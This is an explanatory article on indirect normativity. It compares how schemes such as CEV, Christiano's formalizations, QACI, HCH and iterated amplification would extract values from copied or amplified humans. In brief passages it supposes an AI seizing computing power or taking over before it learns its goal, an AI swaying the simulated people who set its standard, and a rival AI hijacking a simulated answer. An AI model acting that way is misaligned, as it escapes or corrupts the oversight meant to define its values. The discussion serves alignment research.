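# Would values worked out by copied or amplified humans match those of the original humans?

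## What is being compared, and why does the match matter?

An AI system that acts on its own needs a standard for telling better outcomes from worse ones. AI alignment is the field that tries to make this standard one that people would endorse. The obvious method is to write the standard down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a different method *indirect normativity*, in which designers give an AI a procedure that determines its values instead of a list of values. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes the idea as "specify a way to specify what we value".

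Some proposals for working out human values start from a model of a human, either a brain emulation or a system that has learned from data to imitate a person. They extend the model's thinking through long simulation, many consultations or repeated training, and adopt the values that come out. Because the model is never exact, these values might not match the ones the original humans would reach after long deliberation.

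### Why not write the values down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, gave a simple picture of what goes wrong with a written list. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, treats human motivation as a sum of components, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, up to a U245 that he picks for illustration. Suppose the programmers manage to transfer ten of these, as V1 to V10. The transfer is sloppy, so V1 does not quite agree with U1. That is the minor trouble. The major one is that U11 to U245 are missing, and an AI that maximizes the sum of the ten will give up any amount of the other 235 for a small gain. His example is an AI that keeps people from harm at the cost of their liberty. (Yudkowsky grants that human psychology does not really run on utility functions; the sum only shows the shape of the failure.)

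A longer list of values can still be incomplete. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake starts with life, consciousness, health, pleasure and happiness, and includes 25 more items. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, calls the list incomplete.

Even if someone did finish the list, it would record what people value now, mistakes included. Arbital's usual example is the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky points to racial segregation on buses, which people alive when he wrote could remember. He also suggests current practices that could horrify later generations, including keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

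Companies still write lists of values because they have models to release. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a written statement of the values it wants them to have, which it calls "no doubt flawed in many ways". In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the company adds that parts of its thinking may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and that it intends to make revisions. That is reasonable as long as somebody is able to make them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed formal statement of values will work for highly capable and autonomous systems, because their own operation creates situations that the statement does not fit. The argument also bears on indirect normativity, at least where the procedure ends in a final statement that the AI keeps permanently.

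### Values after reflection

Yudkowsky introduces the alternative with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and guesses that it is in box A when it is actually in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's usage, is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolating* Fred's volition means working out what he would want under better conditions like these. For a single person, Arbital lists three directions of improvement: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, with some added self-control. As an example of better self-understanding, someone might campaign against green shoes out of what feels like public spirit, then stop after realizing how much of the motive was spite toward the people who wear them. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal to do this for all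 of humanity and to act where the extrapolated wishes agree. LessWrong, a forum and wiki where much of this debate took place, lists similar, older ideas in philosophy, including Rawls and Goodman's reflective equilibrium (adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit) and the ideal-advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton.

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that his own preferences have a simple specification, and adds that if they do, he certainly does not know it. So he defines the utility of a world w this way:

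U(w) = how good I would judge this world after an idealized process of reflection.

Nobody has carried out the reflection, so an AI with this goal is uncertain about U and picks the action with the highest expected U. It can still be confident about some outcomes. For example, Fred has never heard of a solar system, but he would plainly not want one tiled with paperclips. Christiano also considers a version that scores actions instead of worlds, and notes that the reflection then only has to be as wise as the AI, because consequences that the AI cannot foresee cannot affect its choice. He thinks a process to which people would entrust the entire future must meet a much higher standard.

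The word "idealized" matters in the definition because not every change of mind is progress. A person can think for a century and end up worse than he began. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) offers one test, under which a new value can count as an improvement on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it. Value drift is change that fails any such test, meaning that the original person would not endorse it. The test is easy to apply to Fred and his boxes but much harder to apply to a new moral outlook, because people often dispute whether the old one contained an error at all.

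Several recent papers reject extrapolated values as a target. *Position* (2026) agrees that present choices are a poor guide, but objects that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. It prefers a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which almost any set of goals needs. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) sees little use in the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. If reflection has no single end point, part of the comparison below lacks a single set of final values to compare against.

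### Two processes and one question about cows

The standard of comparison is the *reference process*, in which accurate humans deliberate for a very long time in good conditions. Nobody can run this process, but an AI project could run a *re-implemented process* that starts from copies of humans, or have its AI reason about one. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave an early version with a simulated person and vast computing power, and claimed only that it cleared a "not terrible" bar.

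| | Reference process | Re-implemented process |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | The original, an actual person or group | A copy, which imitates the original inexactly |
| Where | A good life among other people | A simulation or some other artificial setting |
| How the time passes | One continuous deliberation | In many designs, a large number of short consultations |
| What later thinking starts from | The original's own memories and conclusions | In many designs, a model of the previous round's output |
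| What comes out | A value formulation that nobody gets to see | A value formulation that the AI adopts |

A *value formulation* is the statement of values, or the utility function, at the end of either process.

LessWrong's page uses the example of whether it is right to eat cows. If a trustworthy AI reports that you would give up beef after thinking about it for a while, the page counts that as real information about what is right. The AI arrives at its report by approximately extrapolating your thinking from "a good model of your actual mind", so both the extrapolation and the mind it starts from are approximations.

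Maria, an invented person, eats beef and feels slightly uneasy about it. In the reference process she reads about cattle, visits a slaughterhouse, argues for years with a farmer and with a vegan friend, and lives a decade without beef to see what she misses. She eventually notices that much of her early resistance came from loyalty to her father, a butcher. After two centuries she holds that killing cows for food is wrong where people have other things to eat.

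Suppose a copy of Maria works on the same question. Yudkowsky allows extrapolation to begin from a complete readout of the brain or from "an approximate model of your mind-state", and Maria's copy is an approximate model trained on her letters and recorded conversations. She wrote often about dinner and almost never about her father. The copy orders what she would order, but its data didn't determine how she would react on the slaughterhouse floor, and that reaction started her thinking. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that behavior is incomplete evidence of the values beneath it, and discusses a proposal that AI systems should follow human-like reasoning as well as reproduce human choices. Reproducing Maria's choices would be enough for a single dinner, but the outcome of two centuries of argument depends on how the copy reasons.

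Even a perfect copy would be in an unusual situation. Yudkowsky warns against extrapolating the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", and wants the extrapolation to include a model of human interaction, partly because other people help to make us nice. Maria's copy has no farmer to argue with and no family dinners. It may also work out that it is a simulation and that its answer will bind everyone else, neither of which the real Maria believed about herself when she thought about beef.

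In many designs, nobody lives through a long period of time. In HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), for example, a human answers questions with the help of copies of himself, who can consult copies in turn. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls this the best precisely specified model he has of "a human's enlightened judgment". One copy of Maria would spend an afternoon on whether cattle suffer, another on what a painless death takes from a cow, and a third would combine their notes. The notes might be excellent, but no copy goes ten years without beef. If those ten years were what changed Maria's mind, the same change would not happen in HCH.

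Each round also builds on the last, so an early error can carry forward. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of paulfchristiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes this structure for a learning algorithm P. Level 0 is P's learned prediction of the human's answers, level n is P's learned prediction of level n−1, and every level needs its own training. Only level 0 learns from Maria. If it slightly understates her unease about beef, level 1 learns from that understated version, level 2 learns from level 1, and so on. The real Maria also builds on her earlier conclusions and can go wrong that way, but her mistakes are at least made by the person whose values are in question.

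Fixing one of these four differences leaves the others in place. A flawless brain emulation is still in a strange room, and a pleasant simulated village doesn't give a copy the squeamishness it lacks and Maria has. Not every difference in the answer counts against the copy. Yudkowsky remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred (versions of him that diverged through quantum chance) would probably write different AIs. If two runs of the accurate Maria can disagree, it seems unfair to ask a copy to agree with her more closely than those runs agree with each other.

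### What would count as a match?

People who ask whether the two processes "match" can mean at least three things. They may want the *same answer* from both. They may settle for an answer that is *almost as good*, judged by the values the original would hold after the reference process. Or they may want an answer that the original, as she is today, *would accept after hearing the reasons*.

Under the middle meaning, the loss is U_R(w_R) − U_R(w_C), where U_R is the utility function that the reference process would output, w_R is the best achievable world according to U_R, and w_C is the world that an AI would bring about if it followed the re-implemented process instead. Utility scales have no natural unit, so a loss means little unless it is compared with something, such as the gain that w_R offers over the current world.

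Maria's case shows how far the meanings can come apart. Set present-day cattle farming at 0, and suppose that after her two centuries she would score three policies like this:

- End slaughter and keep small herds on pasture: 100.
- End slaughter and let the breeds die out: 96.
- Continue slaughter, but make it painless: 30.

Suppose too that Maria as she is today, after an evening of explanation, would reject both policies that end slaughter, and would accept painless slaughter. She is persuaded by the argument that a cow has no plans for tomorrow, so a painless death does it no harm. In the reference process, she needed forty years to see what was wrong with this argument.

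If the copy recommends herds on pasture, its answer matches that of the reference process, but the living Maria rejects it. If the copy recommends letting the breeds die out, its answer differs from the reference and loses 4 percent of the possible gain, and she rejects that too. She accepts only the recommendation of painless slaughter, which loses 70 percent of the possible gain.

When an AI will act on the result, the loss is what matters, and it is easy to misjudge from the text of a value formulation. Two formulations can agree on nearly every question anyone thinks to ask and still lead to very different worlds if one lacks a component such as liberty and a strong optimizer trades it away. A real disagreement can also cause little loss, as with the dying breeds.

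Acceptance is the only one of the three that anyone could test, because the test needs a living person and an explanation, while the other two need the result of a process nobody can run. It would also remain usable if the critics are right that reflection has no single end point. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky holds that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But acceptance depends on how much explaining one allows. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by *distance*. At short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained; at medium distance, you would first need extended education and argument; at long distance, your present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. A conclusion two centuries away will often fall outside the short range even when it is correct. People can also be brought to accept a conclusion by bad means. LessWrong's page points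 out that the things that change people's minds might include spinning patterns that hack a human brain, so the reasons have to be ones the person would still regard as reasons afterwards.

Arbital's Greeks face both sides of this. Suppose they build a CEV mechanism, check its output before switching it on, and find no glorious deaths in battle in the future it describes. They are horrified and tempted to overrule a process that worked. If they instead refuse on principle to look, and the mechanism has a fault, it turns their world into paperclips.

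## How could a model of one person be made to deliberate for centuries?

Nobody can keep a person alive and thinking for several centuries, so Christiano's formalization of April 2012 mathematically defines what a modelled person would eventually conclude and leaves an AI to reason about the definition. He did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible".

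### A person at an infinite computer

The construction begins with data about one person, such as detailed brain scans. H is the mathematical model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. Given what the person perceives, H outputs what the person does next. The search would need far more computing power than exists, but nobody has to run it, because the definition only has to specify which model it would find.

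H then gets a computer, T, with no limit on memory or time. T is not intelligent. It could be specified by the textbook definition of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or by a formal description of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. H types input to T and receives whatever T prints.

Christiano expected H to begin by programming an extremely pleasant place to live and then to look for company. These companions could be copies of H, emulations of other people, or people recovered from simulations of whole worlds like Earth. It is unclear how well anyone would cope alone until then. Once the community exists, its members can spend as long as they like on ethics and AI design.

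In Christiano's own account, the process ends by outputting a single number, though *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes the output as a utility function. The AI tries to make this number as large as possible. This goal is confusing at first, because a mathematical definition without free variables has one fixed value, which no action can raise in the ordinary sense.

The community can get around this by using T to simulate the outside world, including the AI. They choose the number based on how the AI behaves, for example 0.9 if it protects people and 0.1 if it harms them. The real AI and the simulated AI run the same program, so if the real one protects people, the simulated one does too, and the number is high. This requires the AI to have a decision theory that treats its choice as determining what all its copies do. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory,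 which works roughly this way. With this setup, the community can steer the AI in detail, and even get it to replace itself with a different kind of agent.

It also resembles a trade, because the simulated people care about the real world but have no power there, while the AI has that power and its goal concerns only a number inside the simulation.

The AI is supposed to estimate the number this process defines without having to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which fixes n exactly. Nobody can count that far, but mathematicians can still estimate n closely.

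H might type a program that never stops, which would hang the whole process. T could cut off any program that runs for more than a million years, but the community will eventually want to run longer computations than any fixed limit allows. One suggested fix keeps the limit and gives T an extra instruction that reveals whether a given program ever halts. No physical computer could have such an instruction, but T only has to exist as a definition. The extra instruction does make that definition somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

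### Could an AI learn anything from the definition?

This AI is supposed to be able to infer that torturing people would probably lower the number, just as the other AI can rule out paperclips for Fred. Christiano reasoned that humans can work this out, and that the AI can do any reasoning humans can.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, objected to the last step. Suppose the designers give the AI a cryptographic hash of the brain data instead of the data itself. A hash is a short string that is easy to compute from the data and practically impossible to reverse. The designers make it long enough to identify one set of data, and they change the definition of H so that it begins with a brute-force search for the data that produce this hash. The search would recover the same data, so H and the number would stay the same. The designers can still conclude that torture would lower the number, because they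 remember whose brain they scanned, but an AI that cannot break the hash cannot reach this conclusion from the formal definition alone.

Christiano replied that the AI does not have to work this out alone. It can notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and borrow their models or ask them. Dai objected that to borrow a human's way of reasoning about people, the AI first needs a usable model of a human. He found it implausible that the AI could build one from raw scans with its initial computing power, which he took to be within a hundredfold or so of what a brain emulation needs. Asking humans is also difficult, because nobody knows how to define "torture" in the formal terms the AI would use to frame its question.

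The hash does refute the general claim that the AI can infer whatever people can infer about the number. Dai admitted he had no strong argument for unhashed scans. An AI that had read a lot of human writing would also be better placed than the one he described, since it would know how people feel about torture and might infer from laboratory records that the hashed data came from a brain. It would still have to connect those observations with a purely mathematical object, and Christiano himself called that part of the scheme doubtful.

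An AI that is slow to learn what its goal favors could do damage before it finds out. It can tell that more computing power would help it learn, and it might consume the world to get it. The usual reply is that an AI able to plan a takeover could probably also guess that its eventual goal forbids a destructive takeover. That may be right, but it assumes that the AI understands people before it becomes dangerous.

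### Could the AI influence the people inside?

Simulation lets the AI and the people inside T influence each other. If those people choose their standard partly by predicting the AI, then the AI's character affects the standard. If they foresee that it will accomplish nothing unless they set an easy target, they may set one, and the AI will have benefited from its character without sending them a message. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought this might be a strong argument against indirect normativity in any form.

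The reply was that the AI does not control anyone who refuses to look at it. The people inside can choose to take no input from outside and can decline to run the AI on T, just as they should decline to run any other unsafe AI there. But Christiano wanted them to look eventually, since that is how they are meant to steer. They have to judge when they understand the AI well enough to examine it safely, and the proposal depends on their judging this correctly.

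Other objections concern the people themselves. A decent person would hesitate to simulate whole Earths, with all the suffering in them, just to find colleagues. Early choices about the environment might affect later ones unpredictably. The community might also conclude that selfishness is correct, and have the AI serve the simulated members and neglect the living humans who built it.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that seemingly technical choices about how to model a person are also decisions about what matters to ethics. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about suffering. The same problem arises in choosing the conditions to simulate, since some people think best on a walk and others lying face down on a couch, and in choosing how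 long to run the simulation. This is a good objection to any claim that the method is neutral. It is weaker as a prediction that the method will fail, because H has an unlimited computer and can change the settings. An H without hunger could decide to add it, though one who had never been hungry might not see why.

### The 2021 revision: ask people who are living their lives

Christiano returned to the problem in the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which is about getting an AI to report what it knows, including things a human observer would miss. He gave two reasons for dropping the earlier definition. His main concern was that it was unclear whether an AI capable of gaining power could reason about something so abstract. His lesser concern was that the 2012 process relied on hypothetical people in circumstances unlike anyone's real life, who might reach bad conclusions, or at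 least different ones.

The new version defines utility through questions that should be easy for the AI to answer. Some are simple predictions about people, and others are predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway. These people live in the real world with an AI to defend them. Each can state what they want or delegate the judgment to someone in a possible future. Maria, the invented beef-eater, might leave the question of cattle to her self a year from now, who might pass it on to her self a year later. If the years go well, her long deliberation takes place during her ordinary life.

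Christiano wanted the people in these predictions to be indistinguishable from real ones, so that none of them would conclude that they existed only to settle a utility function. He also wanted them to say what they would like to happen next in their own world, rather than judge strange worlds from outside. The AI counts a possible future as a failure if it cannot provide what the people there ask for. For example, a future in which the AI has neglected to gather resources fails when somebody eventually asks for something it cannot provide. This gives the AI a reason to avoid that future without the people in it ever having to rate their situation as a whole.

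A chain of delegation may lead to a person in a very improbable future. An AI can predict her poorly even if it is excellent at predicting likely futures, which is all it needs for power. Christiano hoped to keep the delegates close to the people who will actually exist. The person at the end of the chain also has a life of her own and is not thinking about today's decision. Copying her into a virtual room to ask her about it would bring back the artificial setting that the revision was meant to remove.

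Christiano also conceded that people might prefer to keep quiet about mistakes in their own history. As they grow wiser, they may see that something early on went wrong, but if they say so, the AI will steer toward a different history and they will not exist. The strong form of the scheme therefore probably fails. He thought that many rival ways of defining values had the same problem in a worse form. His immediate aim was only to learn which questions an AI would have to answer honestly before anyone could build on its answers.

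### QACI: a week that somebody really lived

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, identifies a person by a file they once had on their computer. The computer generates a large block of random data, a gigabyte in Leake's story, and shows it to the person as the *question*. The person spends a set time with it, one day in the first version, and then saves an *answer*. The AI does nothing until the answer exists, and then its goal depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been some other text, such as "what should the utility function be?" padded with spaces to the same length.

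The random data serve as coordinates, because a gigabyte of random bits will almost certainly not occur by chance anywhere else. They carry no information about the user's values. One critic complained that a single question and answer covers hardly any of what a brain can do. This would defeat the proposal if the AI had to learn the user from that one example, but it can learn about her in any other way too, including from a brain scan. Because the interval ends before the AI starts, the AI cannot pressure her into easy answers. A little of the 2012 worry about influence through prediction remains, because she can still think about the AI.

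Leake and Persson, working at a research group called Orthogonal, turned the idea into mathematics. Their central device is a pair of programs, f and g. Program f takes a complete state of the world, ω, and splits it into the file b and everything else, τ. Program g takes a file and τ and rebuilds a world. The pair has to satisfy two conditions:

f(ω) = (b, τ)

f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every other file b′ of the same length.

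Given such a pair, one can replace the question by computing g(b′, τ), a world that matches the original except for the file. Many pairs will pass, including some perverse ones. Leake and Persson therefore give more weight to simple programs, fast programs, and programs whose altered world shares most of its past with the real one. Within the stretch of time they search, they also prefer the nearest world-states, so that nobody can divert the search by planting copies of the file later.

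To find the answer, they search the futures of the altered world for a file that carries a signature. The signature is a hash of the answer joined to its question, and it takes a lot of computation to produce. It is 2^31 bits long, or about 268 megabytes. Without it, any stretch of bits in the future could be mistaken for the answer.

The reply is a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions between 0 and 1. The AI cannot be certain that it has located the right person or predicted her correctly, so the scheme combines the scores over all its hypotheses. In its simplest form, leaving out several normalizations, the rule is:

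Score(a) = Σ P(h) · u_h(a)

Here P(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, and u_h is the scoring that the person would supply if h were true.

Suppose a hostile party controls 5 percent of the weight in the average. If the honest hypotheses score action A at 0.90 and action B at 0.88, the hostile party can score B at 1 and A at 0. B then wins by 0.886 to 0.855, although the honest hypotheses score it 0.02 lower than A. But an action that the honest hypotheses score at 0 cannot get above 0.05. A critic suggested drawing one hypothesis at random and following it, which leaves a 95 percent chance of no interference and a 5 percent chance of complete control. On these figures averaging looks safer, provided the honest scores reflect the true stakes. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder for one scoring to threaten the others.

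### A century in 5,200 weeks

One interval is short, but an answer can ask for another interval, with the answer as its question. Write Q(x) for what Maria would save at the end of a week if she found text x on Monday morning. The chain is then:

a₁ = Q(x₀), a₂ = Q(a₁), and so on up to a₅₂₀₀ = Q(a₅₁₉₉).

A chain of 5,200 one-week links adds up to a century of work. In link 1, Maria opens a file that asks how an AI should score its actions, thinks for a week and saves her notes. Link 2 begins on the *same* Monday with the same Maria, who remembers nothing of link 1 but finds its notes on her screen. In link 40 she might spend Wednesday at a slaughterhouse and write down what she saw. The Maria of link 41 can read the description, but she has never been there. Every Maria in the chain is the same age and has the real town, telephone and friends of that one week.

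Reading time soon becomes the main limit. If Maria spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week reading the notes, at 250 words a minute, she can read about 150,000 words. If each link adds 5,000 words, the notes reach that length after 30 links, and from then on somebody has to summarize them. The file would still have plenty of space, since a gigabyte less the signature holds some 120 million words, which would take her about 8,000 hours to read. Leake suggests that the file could also carry software, such as a program for searching the notes, which successive links improve. The chain can also branch. A link can request fifty parallel weeks and then one more to combine their results, and Maria can decide this as she goes.

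If Maria spends 30 hours of each week on new work, the chain yields 156,000 hours of new work. These hours may not match a century of thinking by one long-lived Maria, because everything she cannot write down is lost at the end of each week.

Long chains also break. If Maria's risk of death is one in a thousand per year and the links are independent, the chance that she dies in at least one of 5,200 links is a little under one in ten. Coffee spilled on her keyboard could do as much harm if the AI treats the resulting characters as mathematics. Leake's remedy is to ask a thousand Marias slightly different versions of each question and discard the garbled replies. This should handle accidents, but it would not stop a dangerous AI that someone else finishes during one of the simulated weeks, if that AI realizes it is in a simulation and writes its own answer. Leake has no complete defense against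 this and hopes it will be rare. Choosing an early enough week might help. Separately, small differences in how the AI predicts Maria can build up along the chain.

A deeper doubt is whether the AI can get the counterfactuals right. By link 3,000, it has to work out what Maria would do if she discovered 57 years of her own notes, and nothing like that has ever happened to her. She at least knows about the scheme beforehand, so the file should not frighten her. QACI also needs an AI that reliably pursues whatever goal the mathematics defines. Nobody knows how to build one, and several critics thought this was the hard part.

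### Wyeth: learn the person, then let the copy act

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) starts instead from the idea that a scan of your brain, run at high speed, would be more capable than you and would probably still care about you. A smarter agent can therefore be aligned with a weaker one. No scanner of this quality exists, so Wyeth proposes to approximate an upload by *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to predict what a person does in given circumstances. The copy itself goes on thinking and acting, rather than producing a formulation of values at the end.

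One obstacle is Yudkowsky's old objection that a predictor has to be smarter than the person it predicts. Suppose Maria would write a particular email once in a million similar situations. A perfect simulation of her produces one email per run, so it would need about a million runs to show how likely that email was. Training scores the program on these probabilities, so it may favor a clever predictor that contains nothing of Maria's mind, and such a predictor might behave quite differently from her in a new situation.

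Wyeth accepts the argument and tries to make prediction easier. If a person's next action is certain, one run of a simulation is enough to predict it, so predicting takes no more computation than simulating. The learner therefore also receives recordings from Maria's brain, which narrow down what she is about to do. If the recordings are too recent, it will just read off a decision she has already made. So the trainers supply older and older recordings as training goes on, and the learner has to fill the growing gap between recording and action with a process that works as she does. They should also start from an untrained network, because a large pretrained model might be much smarter than Maria from the outset, which would be dangerous if the other precautions failed.

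The plan depends on a condition that Wyeth calls its biggest obstacle. The recorded features have to screen off the outside world, so that once the learner has them, nothing else would help it predict Maria:

P(action | features, rest of the world) = P(action | features).

If Maria's sister telephones during a session and the features leave out the call, the learner has to predict the sister, and perhaps the news that made her ring, in order to predict Maria's next sentence. The learner then becomes a model of the world in general, with the capabilities that implies. If the features include the sound of the call as Maria hears it, the learner only has to model how she responds. Training would need a very carefully controlled environment, and Wyeth does not know how hard that would be to arrange.

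A copy could deliberate for centuries by running much faster than a human. At a hundred times human speed, it would get through a century of thought in a year. At ten thousand times, it would take less than four days, though Wyeth suspects that a copy so much faster than everything around it might go insane. The copy would also have to learn the way Maria does over that century, and standard methods for training a fixed network do not provide for that. Wyeth says there is still no theory of this kind of learning. A much shorter run could also be useful, since twenty seconds of emulation might warn a person that she is about to regret a step in her reasoning.

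Wyeth expects a copy to drift from its original unless it keeps studying her, and thinks that close alignment would probably decay into ordinary goodwill. A commenter pointed out that his own values had changed within ten years at normal speed. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought most of that endorsement comes from people judging the change by the values it gave them, and only about a tenth from real agreement between the earlier and later selves. Neither had data. The dispute matters more for a copy whose conclusions are supposed to be hers than for one that only has to protect her.

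### What each design asks of the copy

| | What picks out the person | Where a century comes from | What the copy has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2012 | A model that explains brain data | Unlimited computing time, inside a definition | Build a world and a community, solve ethics, judge the AI |
| Christiano, 2021 | Predictions about people in real life | Delegation to later people | Say what it wants for its own future |
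| Leake and Persson | A random file from a past week | 5,200 weeks joined by notes | Do a good week's work on notes it has never seen |
| Wyeth, 2025 | Behavior and brain recordings | A learned model at high speed | Learn and change as the original would, and act |

The 2012 copy has the hardest task because it faces the strangest situation with the least help, and a fault in it shapes everything its community later becomes. The 2021 version requires much less of any one person and relies mostly on the AI's forecasts. Leake's Maria has to act as herself for only a week at a time, but she has to do this 5,200 times and should be unusually good at writing notes.

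Wyeth's copy has to stay accurate while it changes. For anyone who wants the original's own conclusions, this is the most demanding requirement in the table. It is also the only copy that its makers could compare with the living original as both change, at least for the first few years. For example, they could give both the same book and compare the two responses a few days later.

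## How do many short consultations replace one long deliberation?

Leake's Marias work one after another, each from the notes of the one before. Christiano's HCH arranges the copies in a tree, in which each Maria passes parts of her question down to further copies. Nobody in the tree thinks for longer than an hour, or a day in some versions. The work periods are short because any version that could be built has to learn from recorded examples of a person doing the work. Trainers could not collect enough examples if each one took a month, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

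### A definition that refers to itself

Write H(q, A) for what a human H answers to question q when she can consult an answering machine A. HCH is a machine that satisfies this equation:

A(q) = H(q, A) for every question q.

The machine appears on both sides of the equation, so there may be more than one solution. Suppose Maria passes every question on unchanged and copies the reply. A machine that always answers "eating beef is fine" then satisfies the equation, and so does one that always answers "eating beef is wrong". In a comment on Christiano's LessWrong post *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it described a worse solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes its readers into giving the same answer themselves. If the machine gives everyone that answer, everyone repeats it and the equation holds. Christiano conceded that HCH has a whole class of solutions unless the chains of questions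 end somewhere, and said he would not simply trust a method to find a good one.

Numbered levels remove the circle:

A₀(q) = H(q, no machine)

Aₙ₊₁(q) = H(q, Aₙ)

At level 0 the human works alone. At level 1 she consults level 0, at level 2 she consults level 1, and so on. Each level depends only on the one below, so for a given H every question has exactly one answer at every level. The Maria who copies out replies gives her own unaided answer at level 0 and every higher level repeats it, so consulting neither improves nor worsens her answer.

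She has to split questions well to get anything more out of the tree. Another LessWrong commenter compared this to a mathematician who sees that a theorem would follow from lemmas A, B and C, and asks for a proof of each. Whoever gets A either proves it or names the smaller lemmas that would settle it. A copy can also pass down a record of the questions above hers, so that the next copy notices if her task depends on itself. A copy can also reply that she made no progress.

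Ought, a research organization that studied how to split up thinking, used an allowance instead of levels in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The first person starts with a fixed number of consultations and decides how many each question may use. HCH is the case with no limit on consultations.

Limiting the number of levels settles what the definition means, but the answer can still depend on the limit chosen. For example, a contrary Maria might always write the opposite of the machine's answer. If she answers yes on her own, at level zero, she will answer no at level one, yes at level two, and so on, so the number of levels determines the final answer. Real people are less contrary, but the definition doesn't guarantee that their answers will settle as the levels increase.

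### One hour each, 127 years in all

Let each person ask ten questions, and put six levels below the first person. The number of consultations is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111.

At an hour each, the consultations add up to about 127 years of continuous thought, though nobody thinks for more than an hour. A million of the consultations, nine in ten, are at the bottom level, where Maria works without help.

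Maria, at the top, sees very little of this. If each copy returns a 500-word page, the bottom level writes 500 million words, but only ten pages reach her, which take 20 minutes to read. Everything else has gone through six rounds in which someone decided what mattered.

It also makes a difference whether Maria asks her ten questions together or in turn. If they all go out at once, the longest chain of thought from bottom to top is seven hours. If she asks them one at a time, each can build on the answer before it, and most of the 127 years can then follow in sequence, but only a page of text passes from one hour to the next. (Ought assumes that answers arrive instantly from the asker's point of view. Otherwise the first person's hour would limit the whole tree.)

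The process described so far is *weak HCH*, where a copy gets a question, sends back one answer and is gone. *Strong HCH* lets people hold conversations and refer to things they have not read. For the second ability, Ought uses *pointers*, labels for data that a copy can pass along without opening. A person can't read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, Ought's usual time limit, but can look at a few items and pass along a pointer to the list. A copy of Maria could send another copy a pointer to thirty years of family letters and ask only whether they mention her father's shop.

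The conversations rely on saving each copy's state. Maria can return to a copy who has already worked on cattle, ask her a follow-up, then restore the earlier state and ask something different. Ought was planning for human workers, who can't be returned to an earlier state. It proposed giving each follow-up to a new worker who reads the written record, and accepted that anything the first worker thought but did not write down would be lost. An emulation could keep its state, so a long enough conversation would in effect extend the copy's life. A model trained only on one-hour records of Maria would poorly predict what happens to her in month eight of such a conversation.

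Ought notes that pointers would let the tree run any computer program, with each person performing a single step. So a million Marias could carry out a program that none of them understands.

How far such a tree could get is mostly guesswork. cousin_it asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. By the same arithmetic as before, that tree contains 1,111,111,111 days, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people had pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus.

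### Amplify, distill, repeat

Nobody can run a million copies of Maria for every question. *Iterated amplification* puts a learned model in the place of everything below the top person. *Amplification* means that the human answers questions with several copies of the current model to help her. *Distillation* means training a model to imitate this combined system and answer in one go. The human then consults the improved model, and the cycle starts again:

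X₀ imitates H working alone.

Xₙ₊₁ imitates H consulting Xₙ.

These are the levels of HCH, with a trained imitation at each level where the definition has the thing itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran the cycle continuously, as four processes side by side:

1. The human H takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to the model X, reads the replies and writes an answer. The trainers record each of her decisions.
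2. A second model, H′, learns from the records to predict what H would ask and what she would answer.
3. H′ takes over H's part. It consults X on a large number of new questions, and the trainers store the answers.
4. X learns to give these answers directly.

At the start, X replies at random, so H gets no help and answers only the questions she can manage alone. X learns those simple answers. H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. This process repeats, with each improvement in X changing the answers it has to learn.

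The real person takes part only in step 1, and even there X replaces the copies she would have consulted. In step 3 H′ replaces her too, so X learns from answers that one model produced by consulting another. H′ also has to keep learning, because X's replies change and H has never reacted to the new ones. After step 4, X answers alone. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to use its own procedure, which may treat a problem as a whole where the human broke it into parts. X may therefore output that killing cattle is wrong without anything like Maria's deliberation having taken place inside it.

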